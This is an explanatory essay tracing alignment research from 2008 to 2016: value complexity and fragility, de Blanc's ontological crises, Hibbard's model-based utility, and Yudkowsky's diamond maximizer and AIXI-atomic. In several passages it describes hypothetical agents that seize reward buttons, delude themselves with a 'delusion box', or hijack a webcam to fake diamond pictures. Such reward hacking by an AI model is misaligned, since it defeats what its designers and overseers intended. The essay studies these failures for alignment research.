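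The most substantial disagreement in the comments under *Magical Categories* came from Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later. Legg agreed that maximising smiles was the wrong goal, but he thought the tank network had failed because it had started from nothing and seen a small, biased sample. He argued that a superintelligent machine would learn from a vast range of sources, so it would form good models of happiness, wisdom and kindness, including the parts that people can't define. Its makers could then open up its "brain", find those models and make them its goals. Researchers took up both halves of this proposal more than a decade later.

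Yudkowsky replied that there is no single good way to sort things. An apple can be classed as a red object, a product of evolution or something to sell. Some categories also depend on a complicated mechanism outside the things being sorted. No simple chemical property separates poisons from other edible substances, for example, because poisons are defined by their effect on the human body. He thought that right and wrong depend in the same way on the details of human moral thinking. Legg answered that he had never seen hemlock but knew it was poisonous, because everyone who tells the story of Socrates mentions it. He said morality is even easier to learn about, because soap operas, politics and a friend's account of a break-up are full of it.

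Yudkowsky then drew a distinction that clarified the disagreement. To predict people, a machine needs to know what they approve of and what they believe is right. But people also approve of things because of flattery, cocaine and arguments whose flaws they haven't noticed, and a machine that only seeks their approval has no reason to set those cases apart. It also has no reason to work out what people would think if they knew all the facts, because their behaviour depends on what they believe now.

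He gave the example of Bob, who believes that a locked safe contains a valuable diamond. Anyone who wants to predict or manipulate Bob needs to know about this belief, but doesn't need to know whether the diamond is there, as long as Bob can't look inside. A very good model of Bob could therefore include his belief but nothing about the diamond itself.

The example of Bob's safe is probably the closest anyone in these exchanges came to the later pointers problem. It is an easier case than morality, because a machine could weigh or X-ray the safe and may already have learned about diamonds independently of Bob. It has no comparable way to check what is right apart from studying people like Bob.

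Legg and Yudkowsky disagreed less than the length of their exchange suggests. Legg limited his claim to human morality as it currently is, and said that a machine with a good model of it wouldn't necessarily adopt it as a goal. Yudkowsky allowed that the step from an accurate model of people's moral reasoning to the idealised version he cared about might be short, and that programmers might be able to take it themselves. If so, Legg's plan needs one addition, a way to tell the machine which changes to people's opinions count as corrections and which as tampering.

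### Value is Fragile

In *Value is Fragile* (29 January 2009), Yudkowsky claimed that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values in detail. This combines two claims. The first, now usually called the complexity of value, is that human values have no short description. Formally, if *U* is a function that ranks outcomes as people would, its Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*U*) is large. The second claim is that leaving out a single part of a person's values can destroy most of the worth of the result.

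A goal can be complex without being fragile. Suppose 100 things matter, and each can go badly (0) or well (1). If the value of a future is the average of the 100 scores, an AI that gets one of them completely wrong still produces a future worth 99% of the best. If the value is the product of the scores, the same mistake makes the future worthless. Yudkowsky thought several, but not all, human values behave like factors in a product. *In Praise of Boredom*, posted eleven days earlier, named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as three whose loss would destroy most of the future's value. A civilisation with every human value except boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it for ever.

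The example of boredom partly answers the reader with the fungal colony. Hardly anyone listing human values would think to include boredom, so a serious omission isn't always obvious. But the reader was thinking of a genie that could predict his answers to questions, and it could easily predict that he wouldn't want to repeat one hour for ever. Fragility, though a serious problem for written lists, is therefore a smaller one for a machine that can consult a good model of the person.

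Two years later, Yudkowsky collected the arguments in *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, a paper for a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence. The proceedings carried a much shorter version, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, which is less gloomy than the essays. In it, Yudkowsky says that Friendly AI is solvable, though not by any simple design, and recommends that an AI learn human values in detail and then refine them by reflection.

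### The evidence for complexity

Nobody has measured *K*(*U*), and no general procedure can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of an arbitrary object, so the case for the thesis is indirect. One argument is that evolution produced human motives through a long series of separate pressures and accidents, without selecting for compactness. Another draws on lists of the things that people value for their own sake, such as the one in the philosopher William Frankena's textbook *Ethics*. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, a later statement of the thesis, says that a programmer couldn't encode Frankena's list in one page of Python. The list has many items, and most also need a definition that separates valuable forms from worthless ones.

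LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* concludes that a random AI is very unlikely to have human values. The arithmetic supports this, since the chance of generating a particular ℓ-bit program by flipping coins is about 2^(−ℓ), which is negligible for large ℓ. But engineers don't choose goals at random. Hibbard was aiming at human happiness, and the argument from random goals doesn't show how far an attempt like his would miss.

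Several objections accepted the evidence about human psychology but disputed what follows from it. One was that nobody needs to give an AI a taste for novelty, because an efficient optimiser has to explore to avoid missing better options. Most intelligent systems would therefore behave as if they get bored. A reader discussing the 2011 paper asked whether that was like saying that an efficient optimiser feels hunger whenever it needs to eat. Yudkowsky thought such an agent would explore only as much as was useful, then spend the rest of its time on the best thing it had found. An agent built to make paperclips would have a reason to look for better ways to make them, but no reason to make anything else.

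Another objection was that human values might be the working parts of some simple purpose, like the parts of the evaluation function in Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. That function had about 8,000 parts, and anyone who lost them could build a new set from the instruction to win at chess. The parts were replaceable because Deep Blue's programmers wanted it to win and didn't care about the parts themselves. But people care about music and their friends for their own sake, and most wouldn't accept some simpler purpose in exchange, even if music and friendship had evolved to serve it.

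It is harder to rule out that people would endorse something simple after enough thought, because someone who doesn't yet know what they would want on reflection can't be sure it would be complicated. Arbital partly concedes this, saying that nobody can definitively establish the thesis without first settling on a theory of what makes something valuable. Until then, the length of Frankena's list is good evidence about what people care about now, but weaker evidence about what they would care about after enough thought.

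Fragility also depends on who is in control, because a slightly wrong goal ruins the whole future only if an agent with that goal controls all of it. In a comment under *Magical Categories*, Hanson doubted that designing "a God to rule us all" was the most likely case to plan for. According to Yudkowsky, both expected enormous technological power, but Hanson expected it to be spread through an economy, while Yudkowsky expected it to be concentrated in a single mind.

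In a later discussion under the same essay, one commenter argued that utilitarianism already expresses morality in a few sentences, with people's preferences as variables to be filled in later. His opponent replied that the theory gives no method for finding their values and no definition of a preference that a program could use. Both were right, since the theory is short because it refers to people's preferences and leaves out the long description of them.

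Conditional Kolmogorov complexity is a standard way to express this. Let *B* be a complete record of someone's brain, and let *K*(*U* | *B*) be the length of the shortest program that computes *U* given *B* as input. *K*(*U*) could be billions of bits while *K*(*U* | *B*) is quite small, because the record would supply most of the detail. So the thesis limits how short a self-contained description of human values can be, but not how short an instruction to find them can be. That instruction would still have to pick out the person's values from everything else in the record, including a craving for sugar, a fear of spiders and a mistaken belief about where the diamond is.

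## 2009 to 2012: Ontological crises, when a goal outlives its model of the world

In the problems discussed so far, the agent's model of the world stayed the same. But a learning agent improves its model and may eventually replace it, and a goal stated in terms of the old model may then have no meaning in the new one. Peter de Blanc, who worked at the Singularity Institute, called this an ontological crisis in his 2011 paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He had discussed the idea as early as 2009.

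### Percepts or states

A programmer can define a utility function over percepts, the inputs that reach the agent's sensors, or over states of the agent's model. AIXI's goal is defined over percepts, so it never has an ontological crisis. The set of possible inputs stays the same however the agent explains them. De Blanc rejected this option anyway, because people who build an agent care about the changes it makes to the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. He wanted to put the information about what people want into the utility function rather than into an outside system that the agent might manipulate.

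Defining utility over states also has a drawback, because a programmer must understand the ontology to assign the utilities by hand. Programmers usually understand an ontology they designed, but they may not understand one the agent learned from experience. De Blanc therefore considered an agent that starts with an ontology its programmers understand and later moves to a better one.

His example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. Because temperature depends on how atoms move, the programmers can write the utility function in terms of atoms. Then the agent adopts quantum mechanics. Atoms are no longer fundamental or even clearly defined, and the new model may not include them. The utility function still requires a list of atoms and their speeds, which the agent can no longer supply.

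The agent's sensors work and haven't been tampered with. It predicts the world better than before, yet it can't rank outcomes. Physicists have a quantum definition of temperature, but they had to work it out, and the old utility function doesn't contain it.

### Dewey's and Hibbard's agents

Two other papers from these years also tried to do without reward signals. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) argued that a capable reward-maximising agent would alter its surroundings to get rewards, whether or not this was what its designers wanted. He proposed an observation-utility agent, which has its own utility function over histories of actions and observations and so has no reason to seize a reward button. Wyeth and Hutter later used this kind of utility function to generalise AIXI.

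It could still have a goal about the thermometer reading, and then it would use the lamp. The design also avoids ontological crises for the same reason AIXI does.

Dewey then described agents that learn what to value. The designers supply a pool of possible utility functions, and the agent weights each one by its probability given the observations so far. Yudkowsky's uncertain goals required the same calculation.

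Bill Hibbard, whose smile-maximising machines Yudkowsky had criticised, instead changed the input of the utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard 2011, published in a journal in 2012) proposed calculating utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the states of that model. Hibbard arrived at this by thinking about his dogs. He couldn't see them as he wrote, but he was confident from his mental model that they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. Because he cared about the dogs, he had a reason to avoid being deluded about them.

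Let *h* be the agent's history of actions and observations, *q* the most probable model given *h*, and *z* a possible history of that model's hidden states. The utility of *h* is then

*u*(*h*) = Σ_*z* P(*z* | *h*, *q*) *u*_*q*(*h*, *z*),

which is the average utility of the hidden histories, weighted by how probable the model makes each of them.

Hibbard tested the idea on the delusion box, an imaginary device that Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had described in 2011. The box lets an agent replace its observations with any others it likes. In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment contains a hidden true-or-false variable that takes a new random value every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. The agent scores a point when the guess it made one step earlier matches the variable. If it watches the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and on half of the remaining ones, for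 an average of 0.875. If it leaves the delusion box on, it can't follow the variable and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box off. If the designers had scored it on matching its observation instead, it could have used the box to make every guess come true and averaged 1.

The argument depends on the agent needing accurate information to do well. Hibbard noted that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing from further observations. He also acknowledged that two examples are not a general proof. Everitt and Hutter later gave a counterexample in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. A designer can write a utility function over states that returns the reward signal in each state, and an agent with that function will delude itself. Hibbard replied to them privately that his functions were different in spirit. He seems right about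 the kind of function he had in mind, but the counterexample shows that defining utility over states instead of observations isn't enough, because the designer also has to choose the right part of the state.

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, an overview from the same period, cites Dewey and Hibbard together for the idea of a utility function over states of affairs. The description fits Hibbard's agent better than Dewey's, whose utility function takes only a history as input. But even Hibbard's agent values states of its model, and the model may be wrong. In his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard wrote that errors in the model will cause errors in the utility function.

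### Matching a description to a learned model

Hibbard's agent needs a utility function before it has a model. For chess this is not a problem because the programmer can supply the complete model at the start. For the physical world, he proposed that the programmer write specifications, which the agent later matches to structures in whatever model it learns. A specification could be a text description, a picture, a recording or a table of numbers. For example, a programmer might set the utility at 1 when John Smith is healthy and at 0 otherwise, and identify John Smith by his name, address, appearance and photographs. Hibbard assumed that matching algorithms would be available and left out their details.

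His other example shows how much depends on this assumption. The environment has three variables, two of which the agent can observe, and the agent scores by matching "the environment variable that is not observed". Exactly one variable in the agent's learned model fits that phrase. Hibbard pointed out that if none did, or more than one, the agent would fail or have to keep searching. If the agent later discovered a fourth variable that it also couldn't observe, its predictions would improve, but two variables would then fit the description in its goal.

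He expected the matches to change as agents kept learning, but he didn't ask how to make sure they changed for the better. He proved that an agent won't choose to rewrite its utility function under certain assumptions, including that nothing in the environment can alter the agent's program and that the agent modifies itself only when doing so is strictly better by its current standards. The proof covers the function but not the match between its terms and the model, so an agent could keep every line about John Smith's health and still begin looking after somebody else.

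### Translating a utility function

To handle a change of model, de Blanc looked for a map φ from the states of the new ontology, *O*₁, to those of the old one, *O*₀. The utility function *U* assigns a number to each state of *O*₀. With this map, the agent could value a new state by looking up the utility of its old counterpart. The new utility function is *U*∘φ, which applies φ first and then *U*.

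A new state may have no exact old counterpart, so φ is a stochastic map that assigns each new state a probability distribution over old ones. If *O*₀ has *n*₀ states and *O*₁ has *n*₁, then φ is an *n*₀ × *n*₁ table whose columns each sum to 1. The utility of new state *j* is Σᵢ *U*(*i*)φᵢⱼ, the average of the old utilities weighted by these probabilities.

Both ontologies are finite state models. At each step the agent sends a motor symbol, such as "left", the world moves to a new hidden state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol. For each action *x*, a transition matrix *T*ˣ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. A single output matrix *A* gives the probability of each sensor symbol in each state. The agent keeps the same motors and sensors when it changes models, which makes the two models comparable.

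De Blanc set three conditions for φ. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that one is a relabelled copy of the other, φ should be the relabelling. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should be nearly a relabelling. He thought the third condition would matter in practice because both models describe the same reality and so should resemble each other.

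He also introduced a map in the other direction to measure how well a map φ works. He wrote it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse. The two maps should allow either model to be used in place of the other. The agent can predict what an action does to a new state by translating the state with φ, applying the old model, and translating the result back with φ⁻¹. That prediction should agree with the new model's prediction. Similarly, the old model's sensor predictions for the translated state, *A*₀φ, should be close to the new model's, *A*₁.

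"Close" here refers to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. If the true probabilities are *p*ᵢ and the approximate ones are *r*ᵢ, the divergence is Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ). It is 0 when the two agree, and infinite when the approximation gives no chance to something that can happen. If only one outcome is truly possible, the formula reduces to −ln *r*, where *r* is the probability that the approximation gave that outcome. Writing *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) for the sum of the divergences over all the columns of two matrices, the agent chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

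Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹).

The two sensor terms follow the condition in de Blanc's text. His printed formula instead has φ⁻¹*A*₀φ and φ*A*₁φ⁻¹, which multiply matrices of incompatible sizes.

In the LessWrong discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a commenter asked why he had chosen this measure, since the divergence of *P* from *Q* generally differs from that of *Q* from *P*. The formula partly resolves this by including terms in both directions, so the total is the same whichever model is called the old one. Another commenter thought any specific algorithm was premature when choosing an ontology raised so many unsolved philosophical problems. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said he hoped to open discussion of the subject.

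### The corridor

In the worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to walk past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc thought the agent should clearly still go to the right end. One could argue, less plausibly, that it should stop one square short, because the old goal square was also the fourth from the left, and in the longer corridor the fourth square is no longer the right end.

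He searched for φ and φ⁻¹ by hill climbing, starting from random numbers and repeatedly making small changes that lowered the total. Different starting points led to different local optima, so he ran the search 10 times and reported the best result. The third column below gives that φ. The last two columns give the translated utilities for his goal and for a different goal, standing on the second square.

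| New square | What the agent sees | Old counterpart under φ | Utility, goal "right end" | Utility, goal "second square" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left end | Square 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Neither end | Square 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Neither end | Square 2 (0.503) or square 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | Neither end | Square 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Right end | Square 4 | 1 | 0 |

The right-end goal carries over to the new model because the agent can sense the right end. New square 5 always produces the sensor symbol "right end", as does old square 4, and no other old square ever does. A map that gave new square 5 no chance of being old square 4 would make the divergence infinite, and a map that gave it any probability short of certainty would still increase the divergence.

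The sensors can't distinguish the three middle squares, so the map has to use the transitions. New square 2 is one step from the left end, like old square 2, and new square 4 is one step from the right end, like old square 3. New square 3 is two steps from both ends, which no old square was, so φ splits it almost evenly between the two nearest candidates. The result predicts rather badly. If the agent steps left from new square 3, it lands on new square 2, but the translated old model gives this a probability of only 0.355, compared with 0.51 for landing at the left end. This prediction adds −ln 0.355, or about 1.04, to the total.

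De Blanc observed that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the old squares, each of which returns to itself with a probability of at least 0.85. But the new middle square has no counterpart in the four-square model, so it returns to itself with a probability of 0.276 and more often comes back as one of its neighbours.

Even so, a stochastic map can work well for goals that come in degrees. If the old squares had utilities 1, 2, 3 and 4, the new ones would get 1, 2, about 2.5, 3 and 4, and the agent would still prefer every step to the right. *Extension & Universality* (2015) later proposed this sort of stability as a test of a desirable change of ontology. The best decision before the change should still be the best after it.

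### The goal of standing on the second square

The second-square goal is harder to carry over to the new corridor. In the old corridor, the goal square was both one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. The programmer had no reason to say which description she meant, since both picked out the same square. In the new corridor, new square 2 is one step from the left end and new square 3 is two steps from the right end. An agent that had always reached its goal by starting at the right end and taking two steps left would now stop on new square 3.

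The translated function gives 1 to new square 2 and 0.503 to new square 3. De Blanc's method computes φ from the two models alone, so the map would be the same for every goal, and 0.503 is not the probability that the programmer would have wanted the middle square. If she meant "two steps from the right end", new square 3 should get 1 and new square 2 should get 0. An agent that thought the two readings equally likely would give each square 0.5.

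Dewey's value learner could represent that second kind of uncertainty with one utility function for each reading, then ask the programmer and update on her answer. An agent with the translated function would have nothing to ask about, because the translation turns the ambiguity into a fixed preference. It would walk to new square 2. That may well be right, but the agent would go there only because the two squares play similar parts in their models.

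The structure of a model can fail to identify a state even when only the labels have changed. Suppose an agent's model of Bob's locked safe has two states, "diamond inside" and "safe empty", and the agent wants the diamond to be inside. No action opens the safe, and no sensor reading depends on what is in it. If the agent moves to a relabelled copy of this model, one map sends each state to its true counterpart and another swaps the two. Both maps make the total exactly 0. De Blanc's first condition rules out using the states' names, so his method doesn't favour the map that preserves the goal.

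Relying on sensors can also bring back the problem that led de Blanc to reject percepts. Suppose that the warm-room machine's first model has only two states, a warm room in which the thermometer always reads 20 and a cold one in which it never does. The machine then learns about a third state, in which the room is cold but a lamp is heating the thermometer. "Warm room" is the only old state in which the reading could be 20, so any map with a finite total has to treat the lamp state as at least partly a warm room, and the translated function has to give it some of the warm room's utility. A better first model would reduce the problem, but the programmer would have had to think of faulty readings in advance. If the old model had allowed a 1% chance that a cold room reads 20, the map could match the lamp state to "cold room" by adding −ln 0.01, about 4.6, to the total, and the transitions might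 justify that increase.

The right end of the corridor was an easy choice of goal for the same reason. The agent can see when it is there, so the programmer could have defined that goal over percepts. The second square is closer to the goals for which de Blanc wanted a utility function over states, because the agent cannot tell from any single observation that it has arrived.

### How far the method reaches

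De Blanc wrote that his algorithm can't handle new sensors or motors, models with time steps of different lengths, or continuous models. It is also impractical for large models. The corridor needs two tables of 20 entries each. A model with 20 yes-or-no features has about a million states, and two such models would need two tables of about a trillion entries each.

De Blanc never returned to the temperature goal. Going from four squares to five changes only how finely the model divides the world, whereas going from atoms to quantum states changes what kind of thing the model contains. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argued that researchers had been treating a range of such problems as one, and it put changes of granularity in a separate category. De Blanc's third condition is most useful for changes of granularity. When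 two models are nearly the same, it makes sense to ask for a map that is nearly a relabelling, but the more serious the crisis, the less likely the models are to match state by state.

De Blanc imagined that, in practice, a programmer would specify utilities for one ontology she understood, and an automatic procedure would translate them to every other ontology in some large family before anyone switched the agent on. He also considered no longer distinguishing uncertainty about which model is right from uncertainty about which state the world is in. The agent would then have a single large model with utilities for only some of its states, and would have to generalise to the rest, which is the task the tank network failed at. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy later compared de Blanc's problem with Wentworth's.

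His last suggestion was to find out how people handle changes in their own models of the world. An agent meant to serve human values would need to know how people reinterpret those values after such a change.

### Ontological crises in people

In the LessWrong post *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) took up that suggestion and doubted that people have a method to copy. He began with a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model contains everyday objects, simple physics, and a little psychology for the people and pets. A prankster "upgrades" the model to particle physics. The utility function needs a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, so it produces an error when it receives something else, and the robot crashes.

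People have known about particles for a long time without having an ontological crisis. In Wei Dai's view, this is because they never replaced their everyday model with physics. They still divide the world into oneself, other people and "dumb matter", and their values apply to that model. They add physics as a set of special-purpose rules for making better predictions in certain situations. A doctor can use what she knows about nerves to treat a patient's pain without deciding which movements of particles are pain.

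Wei Dai thought this arrangement hides some gaps. In the everyday model, pain is something like a label attached to a person, which a utility function can read, but physics has no such label. Selfishness is also simple in the everyday model, since it only requires treating the object called "self" differently from the others. An AI whose model contained only particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

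One reader answered that he had no trouble eating apples after learning that they are made of atoms. Another asked for an example of the supposed crisis causing trouble in practice, and was asked in reply when a fetus or a baby becomes able to feel pain that matters morally, and whether animals can. These disputes fit the diagnosis, although they are old and many people argue about them without thinking of particles. People who agree about pain in obvious cases disagree when they have to decide from physical facts which objects the label applies to.

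The usual example of an ontological crisis in a person is a believer's loss of faith. LessWrong's wiki entry *ontological crisis* describes the person as having to rebuild their preferences under a new world view. Wei Dai thought this was a mild case at most, because a world with people, matter and no gods is the old model with the number of gods set to zero. A commenter disagreed, at least for someone who ranks God's displeasure above every other consideration, because that person must now make every decision using concerns that had almost never decided anything before.

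Another commenter distinguished things that turn out not to be fundamental from things that turn out not to exist, and thought the second kind much harder to deal with. Apples still exist after someone learns that they are made of atoms, so a goal about apples still refers to something. De Blanc's method cannot distinguish the two cases, because each column of φ has to add up to 1, which gives every new state some old counterpart. For example, if every state in a believer's old model contained God, the translated utility function would still rank worlds without God by how closely they resembled worlds in which God was pleased.

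A more optimistic reply was that no crisis need occur, because values about everyday things were about the real world all along. The world produces a person's mental map by a definite process, and the person then uses their values to judge what is on the map. Combining the two steps gives a function from physical states to value judgements, so nobody has to redefine anything. The construction is sound, but it has the same weakness as a goal about the variable in the warm-room machine. A convincing fake produces the same map as the real thing, so it receives the same value. To exclude fakes, someone would have to specify which ways of producing the map count as perceiving the world correctly.

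Wei Dai also took seriously the possibility that no good translation exists. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so they would accept only a principled way of carrying their values over to physics. Evolution put their everyday model together piecemeal, so there may be no principled way to translate it. In that case, he suggested, people might have legitimate grounds for nihilism, and would be no better off than the robot. A commenter thought the problem was instead that there are too many translations. If the only requirement is that the robot still collects change in the kind of house it was built for, a great many utility functions over particles will meet it, and they differ about everything else.

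This hardly matters in practice for the robot, since any owner could say which of them is right. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, complained that writers on the subject tend to choose such examples, where it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. Wei Dai himself worried about a future in which minds run as many copies on unfamiliar hardware, or merge into groups with no clear boundaries. A commenter on his post raised the case of someone who wants to weigh everyone's views equally. If one voter becomes a thousand running copies, "one vote for each person" and "one vote for each mind" no longer give the same count, and someone who used to believe in both may never have had a reason to choose between them.

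## 2013 to 2016: The diamond maximizer and ontology identification

A robot that collects spare change and an agent that walks to the end of a corridor both have short, clear goals, but either could lose its goal when its model of the world changed. A long list of values therefore can't be the only source of trouble. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) turned this observation into a research problem by asking how to write a program that, given unlimited computing power, would create as much diamond as physically possible.

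He had been meaning to write up such problems for some time. In the meeting transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, he said he needed to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps on Facebook at first. The Singularity Institute had by then changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, used the diamond example three months before Yudkowsky's article, and Rao Pärnpuu's thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* credits it to a paper Soares wrote in 2014. Neither Soares, in his early 2015 report, nor Yudkowsky, in his article, says who thought of the example, and it may simply have been circulating at MIRI.

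### Why diamond

Yudkowsky defined a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms with covalent bonds, which are bonds of shared electrons, to exactly four other carbon atoms. The utility of a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend in this state, as clocks travelling with them would measure it. In symbols,

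*U* = Σᵢ ∫ *d*ᵢ(τ) dτ,

where τ is the time on atom *i*'s clock, and *d*ᵢ(τ) is 1 while the atom has its four bonds and 0 otherwise. A one-carat diamond contains about 10²² carbon atoms, so it adds about 10²² atom-years for each year it lasts. Yudkowsky left the exact meaning of "bonded" to the reader. Any precise definition would do, as long as the highest score didn't go to something that nobody would call a diamond.

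An early version of the page defined diamond as carbon atoms bonded to three other carbon atoms instead of four, until a reader named Malcolm Ocean questioned it. Carbon with three such bonds is graphite, so an agent with that goal would have filled the universe with graphite. The mistake was in the content of the definition, and changing one word fixed it. The page used diamond as its example because such errors are easy to find and correct, whereas errors in a definition of human happiness aren't.

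Maximizing diamond is a simpler goal than satisfying human values, and the problem allows unlimited computing power, but nobody could write the program. Yudkowsky concluded that the complexity of value was not the whole difficulty of alignment. Because his argument rests on the lack of a solution, it shows that something else is hard but not how hard. In a comment on the article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called diamond a good example to have at hand, but doubted that it was much easier than the real problem.

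One reason for his doubt may be how much the problem still includes. Yudkowsky put the program on a very large physical computer, so the agent is part of the world it is rearranging. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) illustrates this with the Heating Up game. A box holding ten prizes offers each agent one. An agent can crack the box open and take all ten, but that requires a very long calculation, and the box destroys the prizes if its thermometer detects too much heat from the agent. Whether the agent should try therefore depends on how hot the calculation makes it. AIXI can't represent this choice, because the environments it considers respond only to an agent's outputs, not to the process that computes them.

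A physical diamond maximizer would also have to keep its goal while rewriting itself or building helpers, deal with other agents that can predict it, and reason about calculations it hasn't finished. Yudkowsky described a simpler version that avoids these problems, the unreflective diamond maximizer. It runs on an imaginary computer with unlimited power outside the physical universe, exchanging only inputs and outputs with the universe, and no other agent predicts its choices. He thought the main remaining difficulty would plausibly be ontology identification, the problem of giving an agent a goal about external things without knowing how its world model will represent them.

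### Unknown substrate and unknown representation

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a companion article, separates two things that programmers might not know. The first is what diamonds ultimately consist of. Defining carbon by its protons raises the question of what a proton is, and if the answer is quarks, there may be something beneath quarks. The article calls this the problem of unknown substrate. The second is how to find diamonds in the agent's model, which programmers might not know even if they knew exactly what diamonds are in the real world. This is the problem of unknown representation, and a finished theory of physics wouldn't solve it.

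The unknown representation is easiest to see in AIXI-tl, a finite version of AIXI that considers only programs shorter than *l* bits that run in less than time *t*. Suppose it has a webcam pointed at a diamond on a table. Each program in its collection takes the agent's actions and predicts the webcam's next bits. Programmers know what the outputs mean, because the outputs have to match the bits the webcam sends, but they don't know what anything inside the program means.

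Three programs could all predict the picture correctly in different ways. One tracks every atom on the table. Another stores a single number for the stone's position and a rule for how it sparkles. The third has only a list of earlier pictures and a method for combining them. To count the diamond, a utility function would have to add up bonds in the first program and look up one object in the second, while the third contains nothing to count. The function would also have to work on every other program that might predict well, without a description of how each one works.

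Arbital gives a more extreme case. A program might predict the webcam by simulating a universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves, then giving that civilisation a reason to predict the webcam. To measure the amount of real diamond, a function would have to find the civilisation in the simulation, decode its thoughts and locate a concept that resembles "diamond". Even then, it would work only if someone in the civilisation had estimated how much diamond exists outside the simulation.

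If the programmers instead asked for pictures of diamonds, which are outputs they can read, AIXI-tl would build something to take over the webcam and show it pictures of diamonds. This is the same kind of failure as the warm-room machine's lamp.

### AIXI-atomic

The obvious fix is to let the agent consider only models that its programmers can read. In Arbital's example, the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei, like physicists in 1900. Their models represent each atom as an object with a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function measures diamond by counting the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects.

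AIXI-atomic is a version of AIXI-tl that considers only simulated universes in this format. Each universe contains one hypercomputer, where the agent runs, and the agent can compute its webcam's output from the simulated light that reaches the lens. The agent assigns each universe a probability, updates the probabilities as it observes, and takes the action with the highest expected number of carbon atoms in diamond. Both kinds of ignorance seem to be gone, because the programmers believe they know what diamond is, and they know where to find it in every model.

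Classical physics gets some familiar things badly wrong, such as the light that hot objects give off, so in Arbital's example the programmers add special rules to cover everything they have observed so far. Then the agent does an experiment that depends on nuclear or quantum physics and gets a result the rules didn't predict.

A physicist would drop the old theory, but AIXI-atomic can't, because all its hypotheses describe universes made of classical atoms. The simplest hypothesis that fits the new results describes a universe containing an enormous computer, also made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam's input.

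Ordinary probability leads to this absurd-sounding conclusion. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plain atomic universe takes 1,000 bits to describe and a universe with the giant computer takes 5,000. The plain universe starts out 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ times more probable. Suppose also that under the plain hypothesis each yes-or-no result of the new experiments is a coin toss, while the simulation hypothesis predicts every result. Each result then halves the plain universe's advantage. After 4,000 results the two are equally probable, and after 5,000 the universe with the giant computer is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times more probable.

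AIXI-atomic then tries to create diamond in the universe outside the giant computer. Real-world diamonds are worthless to it because it takes them to be part of the simulation, and they contain no type-6 objects, only whatever the computer uses to represent quarks. According to Arbital, it isn't obvious how such an agent would behave, and it might do nothing that anyone would recognise as making diamonds.

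Could the programmers fix this by letting the agent believe in quarks? Suppose it considers every kind of physics, but its utility function still looks for type-6 objects, finds none in a universe made of quarks, and returns the same number *c* every time. Let *A* stand for "the universe is made of classical atoms" and *Q* for "it is made of quarks". The expected utility of an action *a* is then

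E[*U* | *a*] = P(*A*) E[*U* | *A*, *a*] + P(*Q*) *c*.

No action changes the laws of physics, so P(*A*), P(*Q*) and *c* are the same for every action. As long as P(*A*) is above zero, the ranking of actions depends only on E[*U* | *A*, *a*], which is what the original AIXI-atomic maximises. An agent that believes in quark universes but is indifferent to what happens in them therefore makes the same choices as an agent that gives them no probability.

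For example, suppose the second agent gives classical atoms a probability of 10⁻¹² and *c* is 0. One plan would turn all the coal on Earth into diamond. If the world is classical, another plan has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a one-carat diamond that lasts a year in the universe outside. The first plan scores 0. The second scores 10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶ × 10²², or 10,000 atom-years, so the agent chooses it and leaves the coal in the ground.

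This failure differs from the one de Blanc described, in which an agent adopted a better model and could no longer rank outcomes. AIXI-atomic can rank outcomes throughout, and nothing in its own calculations would indicate a fault. The failure is also not wireheading, because AIXI-atomic does not value its webcam or its memory for their own sake and would reject a fake diamond if it could detect one. Its goal is about something outside itself, but that thing does not exist.

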